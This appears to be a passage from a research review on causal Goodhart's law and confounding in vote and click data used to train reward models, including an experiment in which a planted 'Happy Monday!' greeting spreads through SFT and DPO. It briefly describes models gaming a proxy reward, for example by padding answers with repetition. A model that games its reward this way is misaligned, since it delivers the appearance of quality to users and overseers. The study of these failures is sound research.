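Causal Goodhart can also cover a wrong target, depending on which quantity is the proxy. If the proxy is the reward model's score and the goal is clicks, a misleading headline that attracts clicks is a success. If the proxy is clicks and the goal is satisfied readers, the same headline fits the general definition of causal Goodhart. Clicks and satisfaction are correlated in past data because interesting articles produce both, but the misleading headline increases clicks without satisfying readers.

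Manheim and Garrabrant restrict the term in a different way, by requiring an intervention. They describe three diagrams in which a regulator is wrong about the causes but only selects among existing cases:

- *Ignored shared cause*: the regulator believes that the metric and the goal are directly linked, but both depend on a third variable. For any fixed value of that variable they are uncorrelated, as "affordable" and bookings are among cheap houses.
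- *Ignored intermediary*: another variable lies between the goal and the metric and adds noise.
- *Ignored additional cause*: something other than the goal also moves the metric, or something other than the metric also moves the goal.

They classify all of these as regressional or extremal Goodhart. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* likewise holds that a mistaken causal structure is not enough to make a failure causal.

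*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes selecting long answers that turn out to be no better, but by Manheim and Garrabrant's reasoning, selection alone should still bring some benefit. If a model writes ten drafts in its usual way, the longest is probably more informative than average, and choosing it is an ordinary case of regressional Goodhart. The benefit disappears when training teaches the model to lengthen its answers without adding information, such as by repeating itself.

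When a word predicts good outcomes only because of a confounder, choosing drafts that contain the word does not improve the outcome. Ten draft titles for one villa all share the villa's price, so picking the draft with "affordable" in it does not pick a cheaper villa. Best-of-N selects among drafts, but it amounts to an intervention on the title, because the price is the same whichever draft is chosen.

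### Accounts built on causal diagrams

Several authors treat Goodhart's law as a whole as a problem of causality. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's Law and Reinforcement Learning* (Ashton, 2021) describes it as an error of causal inference and tests standard learning algorithms on a small invented problem. An off-policy algorithm, which can learn from actions taken under some other behaviour, learned to act on a variable that was correlated with the goal but did not cause it. An on-policy algorithm, which learns from the results of its own current behaviour, avoided the error. A log of old titles is off-policy data, but one toy problem is weak evidence of how often large models would make this error.

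In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, a 2025 workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi ask more generally whether the proxy and the true goal diverge when a model learns from data without accounting for its causal structure. They conclude that this does happen, and they distinguish three causal structures. Each contains a true goal, a proxy metric, the covariates from which the model learns and, in some cases, hidden variables.

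The first structure is classic confounding. On the rental site, price is the hidden variable, the words in the title are the covariates, bookings are the goal, and the proxy is a score computed from the words. The second is "mirror confounding", which Majka and colleagues present as new, and the third is a "cascading" structure they adapt from earlier work. Their abstract names the second and third structures but doesn't specify which variables cause which.

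The broadest claim comes from Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a post from the research group Convergence Analysis. It holds that every Goodhart problem stems from misunderstanding how three things are causally related: the intervention, the target and the measure of the target. The basic diagram is a chain in which the intervention affects the target and the target affects the measure. Someone can be wrong about three aspects of it:

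- *Structure*: which variables and arrows exist. Drug developers aimed at the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, which may be only a symptom.
- *Function*: how strongly, or in what shape, one variable affects another. Doctors advised keeping small children away from allergens, which turned out to make allergies more likely.
- *Randomness*: how the unexplained part of a variable is distributed. A planner who underestimates how often very severe accidents occur will prepare too little for them.

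Confounding is an error of structure, because the developer draws an arrow from the word to the bookings where none exists. The UltraFeedback model's error was one of function, because it had the right causes but the wrong weights. With a misleading headline, the developer treats clicks as a measure of satisfaction and overlooks the arrow that runs directly from the headline to the clicks.

Mateusz disagrees with Manheim and Garrabrant about whether causal Goodhart requires ignorance. Manheim and Garrabrant state that a failure like the one in their windmill example can happen without uncertainty or incorrect understanding. Mateusz replies, in effect, that an intervention cannot change a complete causal diagram, so if building windmills breaks the model, the model left out the effect of windmills on wind.

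Mateusz's position is hard to refute because it is close to true by definition, since anyone who knew every relevant relationship could work out the best action. It also stretches "causal" to cover a misjudged accident rate, even though every arrow in the causal diagram may be right. For a developer with a log of titles, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether the title causes the bookings, because an experiment can answer it.

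### Accounts without causes

Other formal work explains Goodhart's law without a causal diagram. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the model $M = G + \xi$, where $M$ is the measure, $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the discrepancy between them. If $\xi$ follows a normal distribution, only a very weak form of the law appears. If $\xi$ follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, meaning that huge discrepancies are more common than huge successes, a strong form appears, in which a higher $M$ goes with a lower $G$ among the cases with the highest $M$.

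That model assumes that the goal and the discrepancy are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when extreme values of both the goal and the discrepancy are very rare. They also give an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed discrepancy, in which over-optimisation sets in at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the discrepancy's tail is.

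These results describe what happens when someone selects cases with a high measure, not when someone sets the measure directly. In the common-cause model of $U$ and $V$, setting $U$ directly brings no gain even when every term is normally distributed. So a developer could show that the errors in a reward are light-tailed and still have a confounded reward. The two lines of work are complementary, and Majka and El-Mhamdi contributed to both.

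### Matching instead of correlation

*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 ICML talk, focuses on the effect of each change rather than the cause of the correlation. Its abstract argues that a surrogate metric should be judged by whether proposed improvements in it match improvements in the target, not by its correlation with the target. According to the abstract, optimisation stops being useful once the improvements no longer match.

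The talk's model is the Watt governor, a device that regulates a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and open the valve again. This feedback keeps the steam supply matched to demand. A developer optimising a surrogate also relies on feedback, keeping a change if the surrogate improves and hoping that the target has improved with it.

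Improvements in two measures can match even when the measures are negatively correlated. Suppose a luxury house gets 40 enquiries and 4 bookings a month, and a cheap one gets 10 enquiries and 8 bookings. Across the site, more enquiries go with fewer bookings. But if a clearer title takes the luxury house to 50 enquiries and 5 bookings, and the cheap one to 12 enquiries and 9 bookings, then enquiries are a good guide for choosing titles. The word "affordable" on the invented site is the reverse case, with a strong positive correlation but no matching improvement.

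Effects on the proxy and the goal can also match at first and diverge later. The first edits to a dull headline may make it clearer, which brings more clicks and more satisfied readers. Once the headline is clear, exaggeration may be the easiest way to get more clicks. A correlation computed from the old headlines would not predict this change.

Medical statisticians have long faced the same problem, because they often cannot wait for the outcome that matters. *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Balcıoğlu et al., 2026) calls a short-term surrogate good if the result of an experiment on it predicts that of a hypothetical experiment on the real outcome. This is close to matching, and it emphasizes treatment effects. One traditional condition requires the treatment to affect the long-term outcome only through the surrogate. Misleading headlines violate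 this condition, because readers who click on them are less satisfied than readers who click on plain ones.

Margueritte and colleagues warn that most causal criteria for a good surrogate are unidentifiable, so they cannot be turned into practical methods for learning one from data. Similarly, confounding, misattribution and a wrong target can each make the matching criterion fail, and a failure alone does not show which is responsible. A developer who sees predicted clicks rise while satisfaction stays flat still has to check whether actual clicks rose. If they did not, the problem is in the reward model or its data; otherwise, better data on clicks will not help.

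## How votes, clicks and ratings are distorted

A reader's vote on a forum answer depends on the answer, but also on when the reader saw it, where it appeared on the page and how many votes it already had. Researchers have measured these influences using experiments and logs. Nearly all of their evidence concerns text that people wrote. It shows that the feedback is distorted, but doesn't yet show that models trained on that feedback learn the distortions.

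An influence on votes does not always cause confounding. Let $S$ be 1 if someone posted a text early and 0 otherwise, and suppose that early posting adds $b$ votes to any text. The error in the record for text $x$ is then

$$E[Y\mid X=x]-E[Y(x)] = b\,\big(\Pr(S=1\mid X=x)-\Pr(S=1)\big).$$

If early posting adds 10 votes, and people post 70% of jokes early but only 50% of all comments, jokes will average two extra votes because of their timing. If people posted jokes early as often as other comments, early posting would only add noise. Most of the studies below measure $b$, the effect of a circumstance such as early posting. Few measure how strongly the circumstance is correlated with the wording, so most show only how large the confounding could be.

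### Time, position and reputation

An early post has longer to collect votes, but luck and timing also affect how many it gets. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) cites a finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The linked page was the same each time, though the title may have changed.

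Dev and colleagues studied 1.9 million answers on three Stack Exchange sites, which cover English, mathematics and computer use. By default, these sites list answers by their votes so far, so an answer with early votes also gets a better position. Good answers tend to have both early votes and a better position.

Dev and colleagues used instrumental variables to separate these influences. An instrument shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instruments were the order in which answers arrived and the delay after the question. An answer that arrives early collects more of the early votes and rises up the page, and they assume that its early arrival has no other effect on later votes. They first predicted each answer's early votes and position from its arrival order and delay, then used those predictions to explain its later votes.

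Early votes and position both affected later votes on all three sites. Ordinary regression estimated the effect of early votes to be 1.8 to 2.3 times as large as the instrumental method did, presumably because good answers attract votes both early and late. It tended to underestimate the effect of position. On the English site the instrumental estimate was 0.40 and the ordinary one 0.22, while on the mathematics site they were nearly equal, at 0.48 and 0.47.

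Nobody can test the assumption behind these estimates with the same data. For example, an early answer may come from an expert, whose expertise could also attract later votes. Dev and colleagues adjusted for the author's reputation, but they concede that it is not a true measure of expertise. They also couldn't see which sort order each voter had used.

Stack Exchange shows an author's reputation score and badges beside each answer, and these affect votes too. Here the instrument was the popularity of the questions the author had answered before. By these estimates, a first gold badge would lift an answer on the mathematics site from 9 points to about 10.3. The effect on the English site was about twice as strong. Reputation could easily become a confounder, because experienced authors may share writing habits, and a model could wrongly attribute their high scores to those habits.

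### One planted upvote

An experiment in *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) gives firmer evidence about the influence of earlier votes. For five months, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly assigned new comments on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit to receive one upvote, one downvote or no vote. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep* reports that 4,049 of the 101,281 comments received the upvote and 95,290 served as controls, which leaves 1,942 with a downvote.

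The planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, according to MIT News. If 50 in 1,000 viewers would have upvoted it anyway, that number would rise to 66. By the end of the experiment, comments with a planted upvote were rated 25% higher on average than the controls.

A planted downvote had no comparable lasting effect. It attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from readers who seemed to be correcting it, and the two cancelled out. In the *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor and his colleagues (2013) also found that the planted votes drew more people into voting, but found little sign that they drew in a different kind of voter. The same kinds of users gave a larger share of upvotes, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

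The 25% figure is an average across topics on one site. Positive herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, "fun" or general news. Duncan Watts, who had run earlier experiments on social influence, asked whether the site's users were unusually positive in general.

Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* describes a similar test that Maria Glenski and Tim Weninger ran on Reddit. Every two minutes for five months, their program picked the newest post and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A vote on Reddit can also change whether a post appears in people's feeds, so the test measures the combined effect of herding and exposure. Glenski and Weninger concluded that sites need countermeasures against people who plant votes.

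A language model would learn little that is false from votes planted at random, because they favour no particular wording. In ordinary use, though, the first votes go to comments posted at a good hour or under a well-known name, and herding then enlarges that advantage. Good comments attract early votes too, so the final scores also exaggerate some real differences in quality.

In a study cited by Dev and colleagues, Glenski and others tested how well Reddit scores reflect people's original preferences. They used an online game to collect judgements on 400 pairs of images from people who could not see any scores or rankings. Reddit scores predicted those judgements poorly.

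### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Choosing which records to use can reduce some distortions. Kawin Ethayarajh and others at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from Reddit posts made before 2023. It contains about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 communities, on subjects from baking to law. Both comments in a pair reply to the same post, and the label marks the one with the higher score.

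Its creators kept a pair only if the comment with the higher score was also the later one. If a comment from noon has 20 points and one from three o'clock has 35, the later comment has won despite a shorter time on the page, and the pair goes into the dataset. If the noon comment has the 35 points, its head start could explain the win, so the pair is left out. (One line of the dataset's description gives this rule the wrong way round, but the definitions of its data fields settle the matter.)

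The rule deals with the advantage of a longer time on the page, but not with these other influences:

- *Earlier votes.* Reddit shows scores publicly. The creators cite the planted-upvote experiment and warn that users who voted independently might have preferred other comments.
- *Traffic and position.* A later comment can still get more views, if it arrives just as the post becomes popular or if a few quick votes carry it to the top.
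- *The author's name.* Readers may recognise a regular contributor.
- *Who votes.* Reddit users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries, and the votes come only from those who chose to cast one.

The rule can also introduce its own bias. The later comment wins every pair the rule keeps, so a reward model that could tell from the wording which comment came later would predict every label without judging helpfulness. An invented example shows how this could mislead the model. Suppose length has no effect on votes, and 60% of later comments are long but only 40% of earlier ones are. The earlier comment wins 70% of all pairs because more people see it. Among pairs of one long and one short comment, the long one should win half the time.

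| Pairs used | Share won by the long comment |
|---|---|
| No advantage from timing | 50% |
| All pairs in the record | 42% |
| Only pairs that the later comment won | 69% |

In this example the correction replaces a bias against long comments with a larger bias in their favour. The size of the new bias in the real data depends on how much the wording reveals about which comment came first. Since SHP gives the time between the two comments in seconds, a developer could reduce the problem by using only pairs posted close together in time.

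Tests on held-out pairs cannot detect these distortions, because the same rule selected both the training and test pairs. SteamSHP-XL, a preference model that the Stanford group trained on SHP and on a set of comparisons between chatbot answers, agrees with 72.8% of the test labels. Some of that agreement could come from timing, herding or reputation. The distortions can also affect later research. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on data from four of the SHP communities and scores the results with a smaller SteamSHP model. If a trained model picked up a distortion in the labels, this test could give it a higher score.

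### What forum and chatbot votes reward

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for the features of text that go with winning in seven preference datasets. For each pair of answers, they subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each difference with a few of 32 features, to find recurring contrasts, and a language model to put these into words. They then estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

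| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit (SHP) | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit (SHP) | A definitive answer without qualifications | +8 |
| Reddit (SHP) | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Reddit (SHP) | A joke instead of advice | +3 |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refusal of the request | −31 |

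Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure whether these features cause people's choices. They add that "features need not be causal in order for models to learn them." On Reddit, readers may like anecdotes, or people who tell them may post at better times. SHP's selection rule may also contribute to the correlation between anecdotes and votes, if anecdotes are more common in later comments.

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Voters see both answers to their own prompt, so posting time and a running score cannot explain which answer they choose. The formatting effect could still be misattribution if the chatbots that use more headings also give better answers. The result for refusals looks more like a wrong target, because voters often prefer an answer that complies with a harmful request, and a developer may not want a model to learn that preference even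 if the votes record it correctly.

The results also depend on who is judging. Jokes and informality correlate with winning on Reddit but with losing in two datasets that researchers built by asking people to rate chatbot conversations.

### Adjusted advertising records against trials

Statisticians can try to remove confounding by adjusting for everything in the record. Advertising is an unusually good place to test this, because large platforms hold rich data on their users and also run randomised trials. The confounding arises because the platform's algorithm tends to show an ad to people it predicts will buy, and because people who spend more time online are more likely both to see the ad and to buy something.

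*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) compared estimates from adjusted records with the results of 663 randomized ad trials on Facebook from 2019 and 2020. The trials measured 1,673 outcomes, such as page views and purchases. Each trial randomly selected which users could see an ad. The researchers then tried to recover the ad's effect without the control group, by comparing users who saw the ad with those who could have seen it but didn't. In the median trial, about 77% of the users who could see the ad did.

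They adjusted for more than 5,000 characteristics of each user, including earlier purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond. One method, matching, compared users with a similar predicted chance of seeing the ad. The other, double machine learning, also used a second network to predict who would buy. The table gives the median lift, which is the extra actions caused by the ad as a percentage of those the same users would have taken without it.

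| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The typical error for a single outcome was larger than these medians suggest. With double machine learning, the median gap between the adjusted estimate and the trial result was 115 percentage points for early steps, 103 for middle steps and 57 for late ones. The adjustment usually helped, removing more than half of the original bias in 52% to 66% of cases, depending on the kind of outcome. In roughly one case in five or six, the adjusted estimate was no better than a raw comparison.

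The errors varied too much for a developer to rely on the estimates even to pick the best campaign. If every estimate had been too high by the same amount, the ranking would still have been correct. For early-step outcomes with a true lift of about 19%, the middle half of the double machine learning estimates ran from 39% to 205%. Where the true lift was about 35%, they ran from 87% to 305%. These ranges overlap so much that the weaker of two campaigns could often look like the stronger one.

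These trials measured the effect of seeing an ad, not of reading one wording instead of another, so the percentages do not apply directly to a log of titles. The campaigns were also all large and came from advertisers who had chosen to run trials. Still, few developers who train on clicks will know as much about each reader as Facebook did. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*, a 2019 review, had already quoted a similar conclusion from earlier work by Gordon and others, that "even good data prove inadequate to yield reliable estimates of advertising effects."

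Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Each time a user loads a page, an auction decides which ad appears, and Facebook did not keep the details of every auction. They cite a 2021 study by Tunuguntla, who had such details because he had built his own system for bidding on ads. Its result matched that of a trial. A site that trains on clicks could similarly record why its ranking system showed each text to each reader, as well as who the readers were.

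## Fine-tuning experiments on forum votes and headline clicks

Distorted records matter to a developer only if training passes the distortion on to the model. Loghmani tested whether it does, using two sets of real records. In the first experiment, a model learned to write forum answers from votes, but Loghmani had planted the phrase that the model might wrongly learn. The second experiment used real headlines with nothing added, but trained only reward models.

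### The "Happy Monday!" experiment

The first experiment uses Academia, the Stack Exchange site about university life, where answers posted on Mondays tend to have higher scores. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and to no others. Voters never saw the greeting, so it could not have affected the scores. The day of the week is a confounder by construction, because it determines which answers have the greeting and is also correlated with their scores.

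After dropping questions with only one answer and texts of 180 words or more, Loghmani had 33,194 answers to 14,319 questions. Of these answers, 4,937 (14.9%) dated from a Monday. Loghmani used 5,000 of the questions for SFT and set aside 3,000 for testing. From the remaining questions, Loghmani formed 11,886 pairs of answers, at most ten per question, and treated the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. This adapts the method of Askell and colleagues.

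Loghmani fine-tuned SmolLM2-Instruct, which has 360 million parameters, with one pass of SFT and then up to four passes of DPO (β = 0.1). Loghmani trained each version five times and had each resulting model answer the 3,000 test questions five times, for 25 runs per trained version.

| Stage | Answers that open with "Happy" | What the data would predict |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.1% | – |
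| After SFT | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| After DPO | 21.2% | 25.5% |

The predicted greeting rate for SFT is the share of Monday answers, because the model saw no dates and could only imitate the rate in its examples.

The further rise under DPO comes from optimisation. In 1,845 of the training pairs, exactly one answer dated from a Monday. That answer won 958 times and lost 887 times, a win rate of 51.9%. The other pairs carry no information about the greeting, because either both answers had it or neither did. By the odds rule for DPO, the ideal optimum multiplies the greeting's odds by

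$$\left(\frac{958}{887}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 2.2,$$

which would take its use from 13.7% to 25.5%. The observed rise to 21.2% corresponds to a factor of 1.7. A short training run may well stop before it reaches the optimum, so the result is roughly what the theory predicts. A win rate barely above half was enough to raise the use of a meaningless greeting by more than 50%.

### Is the Monday skew real?

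The skew may be due to chance. If Monday answers were as likely to win as to lose, a gap of 71 or more in either direction would occur about one time in ten, so the skew is not significant at the usual 5% level. This calculation also overstates the evidence for a real skew, because it treats the pairs as independent when up to ten of them can come from one question. The higher average score on Mondays is not conclusive either, because a few very popular answers can raise an average without changing how often Monday answers win.

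The 25 runs show how much the result varies with the random seeds used in training and writing, but they do not help with the skew, because every run used the same pairs.

The greeting spreads whether the skew is real or due to chance, but the developer needs a different remedy in each case. With a hundred times as many pairs, a typical chance skew would move the optimum by only about half a percentage point, while a skew caused by the Monday itself would remain. The experiment therefore shows that DPO amplifies small skews in its data, but it is weaker evidence that confounding produced this skew.

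A control with random markers would strengthen the claim. Loghmani could have put the same greeting on a random 15% of answers, trained the model again, and repeated this many times with new random draws. If the greeting became more common on average in those runs too, something in DPO other than the votes would be responsible, such as a general tendency to favour openings that are already common. The runs would also show how much the greeting's frequency can shift by chance. At β = 0.1 it can shift considerably. By the same formula, the optimal frequency would be between 9% and 20% for about two thirds of random markers.

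Another control would add a matching greeting to answers from each of the other days of the week, such as "Happy Tuesday!" on Tuesday answers, giving seven greetings with different win rates. If each greeting's frequency after fine-tuning followed its win rate, and the greeting for a low-scoring day became rarer, it would be hard to attribute the changes to anything but the votes.

### A planted phrase compared with a natural one

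Loghmani's greeting appears in every Monday answer and in no others, but real phrases are rarely tied so closely to one circumstance. Suppose that writers used some harmless phrase in 20% of Monday answers and 10% of other answers, and that Monday answers kept their 51.9% win rate. Answers with the phrase would then win about 50.2% of the pairs in which only one answer had it. The odds of an answer containing the phrase would rise by a factor of 1.1, and its use would go from 11.4% of answers to 12.4%, a change few developers would notice. The planted greeting makes a weak effect visible, which is a reasonable aim for a demonstration, but the rise from 13.7% to 21.2% is not an estimate of how far ordinary phrases would spread.

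A stronger confounder than the day of the week, such as the price of a rental, would spread even loosely linked phrases further.

One sample of the model's writing suggests what natural cases might look like. A computer science student asks how to get professors to answer every question in an email, not just the last. The SFT and DPO versions both begin "Happy Monday!" The DPO version also uses bold type and links twice to the same Wikipedia page, on reciprocity, in an answer that makes little sense. Loghmani suggests that it learned the formatting and the links from high-scoring answers. Good answers on the real forum may well cite their sources, so links would correlate with votes, and a model could learn to add links without learning to find anything worth citing. This is only one example, and if the quality of the answers explains the correlation between links and votes, it would be a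 case of misattribution rather than confounding.

### Headlines with and without their rivals

The second experiment uses headline tests from Upworthy, an American media publisher founded in 2012 that became famous for testing its headlines. The tests were randomised, so they show which headline readers preferred, and the experiment needs no planted phrase. According to *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021), editors wrote several "packages" for an article, each with a headline and an image. The website assigned each visitor's browser session to one package at random and recorded whether the visitor clicked on it. The archive holds 32,487 tests, 150,817 packages and about 538 million assignments.

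Loghmani selected 17,682 tests in which the image stayed the same and only the headline changed. Within each test, Loghmani compared every pair of headlines and kept the pairs whose click-through rates differed significantly at the 5% level. This gave 41,624 pairs. Because of the random assignment, the difference in clicks within a pair should be due to the wording. (Some winners will be lucky, particularly because Upworthy's editors watched the results as they came in and stopped a test when they were satisfied.)

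Loghmani built two training sets from these pairs. The experimental set contains 24,842 pairs, each labelled with its winner. For the observational set, Loghmani picked one headline at random from each test in the training data, kept its click-through rate and discarded the other headlines. The result resembles the log of a site that publishes one headline per article without testing alternatives.

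The reward models used Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 12 billion parameters, to turn the opening of an article, its posting date and a headline into an embedding. Loghmani left Pythia unchanged and trained a small output layer, or head, on top of the embedding. The head learned to identify the winner of a pair of headlines when trained on the experimental set, and to predict the click-through rate of a single headline when trained on the observational set.

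Both kinds of model then ranked the headlines in 8,387 held-out pairs. Loghmani measured the results by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model favours headline A more strongly in a randomly chosen pair that A won than in a randomly chosen pair that headline B won. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

Pythia-12B reached an AUC of 0.82 when trained on experimental pairs and 0.74 when trained on single headlines. If the strength of the model's preferences follows a normal distribution, these figures correspond to picking the winner in about 74% and 68% of pairs, respectively. Loghmani found the single-headline result encouraging because the model had still learned a good deal about which headline would win from a log with no comparisons.

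For single headlines, the likely confounder is the appeal of the article. A model may attribute clicks to words that often occur in stories about a popular actor, when any story about the actor would have brought those clicks. Visitors also differ from test to test. Upworthy's staff told Matias and colleagues that when many people shared an article about a celebrity, the celebrity's fans could make up most of the site's visitors for a day, and so most of the participants in any test running then. Random assignment evens out such differences within a test, but not between tests.

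Loghmani's artificial log lacks at least two sources of bias that a log of Upworthy's ordinary traffic would contain. A coin toss decided which headline to keep, whereas an editor would have kept the one that seemed best. The clicks also come from visitors whom the site assigned to headlines at random, while a published headline reaches readers through ranking algorithms and shares. Upworthy's staff was also unusually experienced, so even its losing headlines may differ from those in other logs.

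### Model size and regularisation

Loghmani repeated the comparison with smaller Pythia models. Larger models ranked headlines better under both kinds of training, but the gap between the two kinds stayed about the same. This could be due to confounding, which a larger model cannot remove, or equally to a shortage of data, since every model in the observational arm had the same smaller training set.

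The choice of regularisation mattered more than a developer might expect. Loghmani used an L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, so a large λ keeps the weights small. Developers normally try several values of λ and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out records. For Pythia-12B in the observational arm, this method gives λ = 18,000, but λ = 50,000 had the best AUC on the randomised test pairs. Models of other sizes also needed a stronger penalty than this method gives.

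According to Loghmani, the held-out records contain the same spurious patterns as the training records, so a model that relies on them scores well on the usual check. This is a practical problem because finding the better value requires randomised comparisons, and a developer with enough of those would have less need of the log.

Larger models generally needed a larger λ. When Loghmani held λ fixed, performance no longer rose steadily with size, because the larger models overfitted more. A developer who switches to a larger model but keeps the same λ may therefore get worse judgments of headlines.

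Part of the difference between 18,000 and 50,000 may not come from confounding, though. Loghmani scored predictions by squared error on the held-out records but by ranking on the test pairs. Suppose a model correctly predicts click-through rates of 1% and 2% for two headlines. A stronger penalty might pull the predictions in to 1.25% and 1.75%, which would increase the squared error but leave the ranking unchanged. A strong penalty can therefore look bad by squared error and harmless by ranking, even in perfectly randomised data. Loghmani could have removed this difference in measures by using ranking for both datasets.

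### Monthly patterns in the clicks

Upworthy's average click-through rate changed from month to month. To find out whether the models were using this pattern, Loghmani averaged the model's predictions by month for each λ and correlated them with the actual monthly averages in the training data. As λ increased, the correlation first rose and then fell, and the best λ for the test pairs came well after the fall. Across model sizes, the models that ranked headlines best also followed the monthly pattern less closely.

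This is only indirect evidence that dependence on time hurts the ranking, because a strong penalty suppresses many patterns at once and Loghmani measured only the monthly one. Predicting the month's average isn't a mistake in itself, since the posting date was part of the input and does help to predict clicks. Two headlines in a test pair share a date, so a simple bonus for a good month would cancel out when the model compares them. The ranking suffers when the model associates the good month with particular wording, for example because the editors often used a certain phrase that spring.

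Loghmani also concedes that the monthly changes may be partly causal. If a new group of editors wrote better headlines, click-through rates would rise because of the wording, and a model that ignored the rise would lose real information. It is hard to tell from the archive whether a rise came from better headlines or from a change in the audience, the articles or the site's layout.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) is a later study of the same archive. A simple classifier trained only on tests from before 25 June 2013 was 3.3 percentage points less accurate at picking the winners of 2015 tests than one trained on the full training data. Training on an equally small sample of recent tests lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and the rest of the drop was within the noise. What makes one headline beat another on the same article therefore seems to have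 changed little in those years, so changing tastes are an unlikely source of the monthly pattern. It remains possible that headlines were better in some months.

A more direct test would be to subtract each month's average from the click-through rates before training. If the AUC then rose towards 0.82 at the same λ, that would show that the monthly pattern was part of the problem. Loghmani developed a similar correction for known confounders, but tested it on simulated outcomes, where the true effect of the text is known.

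### How much of the gap is confounding?

The two arms of the Upworthy experiment differ in several ways at once:

| | Experimental arm | Observational arm |
|---|---|---|
| Headline packages | 27,745 | 7,285 |
| Each training example | Two headlines for one article | One headline |
| Label | The winner, if the difference is significant | The click-through rate |
| Training loss | Classification | Squared error |
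| Effect of the article's appeal | Cancels out | Remains in the label |

(One passage of the paper gives 8,499 packages for the observational arm. The figure of 7,285 comes from its table of statistics and matches its statement that the arm has about 26% as many packages.)

Only the last row of the table concerns confounding, and only to the extent that appealing articles also get different wording. Otherwise their appeal just adds noise to the label.

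The labels also differ in quality. An average package in the archive had about 3,600 viewers and a click-through rate of 1.5%. At those values, two headlines' rates must differ by nearly 0.6 percentage points, for instance 1.2% against 1.8%, to count as significantly different. The experimental arm therefore contains only fairly clear results. A single headline's rate, by contrast, has a random error of up to 0.4 points either way, and no filter removes the unclear cases.

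Jung and An's results suggest how much the other differences could matter. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B only on randomised Upworthy tests, so the article does not confound their comparisons. The model picked the winner in 86.5% of test pairs when trained on all the training data, and in 77.8% when trained on a random quarter of the tests. This 8.7-point drop is larger than the gap in Loghmani's experiment, which is roughly 7 points when converted to accuracy.

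The same cut hardly affected a simpler method that Jung and An tested, a classifier trained on fixed sentence embeddings. Training it on a quarter of the data lowered its accuracy only from 74.7% to 73.6%. For the reward models, Loghmani also trained only a small layer on top of fixed embeddings, but Pythia-12B's embeddings are much longer, and a layer with more weights usually needs more data. The smaller dataset could therefore explain most of Loghmani's gap or only a small part of it, depending on which of Jung and An's methods is the closer comparison.

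The choice of loss probably explains some of the gap too. Jung and An's Qwen3-8B reached 85.5% accuracy when trained to pick the winner of each pair, but 82.7% when trained to predict click-through rates. They had subtracted each article's average from the rates, so the article's appeal doesn't explain this drop of nearly 3 points.

Jung and An's main method gives each article its own appeal term, so that a headline gets no credit for the story behind it. They also trained a variant with a single term for all articles, which would have come close to measuring confounding if the training had converged. Accuracy dropped by 34.4 points, but because the training failed to converge, they do not treat the drop as a measure of what the article terms contribute.

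The Upworthy data would allow a cleaner test. Let $y$ be a headline's click-through rate, $\bar y_a$ the average rate in its own test, and $\bar y_b$ the average in another test chosen at random. A developer could train the same model on the same single headlines, with the article's opening and date left out, using three different labels:

- $y$, the rate in the record. The article's appeal affects the label and may be correlated with the wording.
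- $y - \bar y_a + \bar y_b$. The label contains as much variation in appeal as before, but it now comes from an unrelated article, so it is only noise.
- $y - \bar y_a$. The label contains neither the confounding nor the noise.

If the model did better with the second label than with the first, the difference would be due to confounding. A further improvement with the third label would show how much noise had hurt performance. Any remaining gap between the model trained on the third label and the model trained on pairs would come from the amount of data, the loss and the filtering of the pairs.

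Until someone runs such a test, the drop from 0.82 to 0.74 is best read as the total loss from having only a log instead of experiments. It is an upper estimate of the loss due to confounding in this experiment, provided that the other differences did not favour the log.

Loghmani also did not train a language model to write Upworthy headlines that score well on the reward model, so the AUC does not show which phrases would have spread. Jung and An use a check that could fill part of this gap, comparing how often a model prefers headlines that have a certain feature with how often such headlines win. In their tests, headlines with a question mark tended to lose, and models trained on the randomised clicks closely reproduced that tendency. The same check on a model trained on single headlines would show which features it overrates.

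### Faults in the Upworthy archive

Loghmani's paper refers at one point to the end of 2023. The archive covers 24 January 2013 to 30 April 2015, so the date must be a mistake, most likely for the end of 2013.

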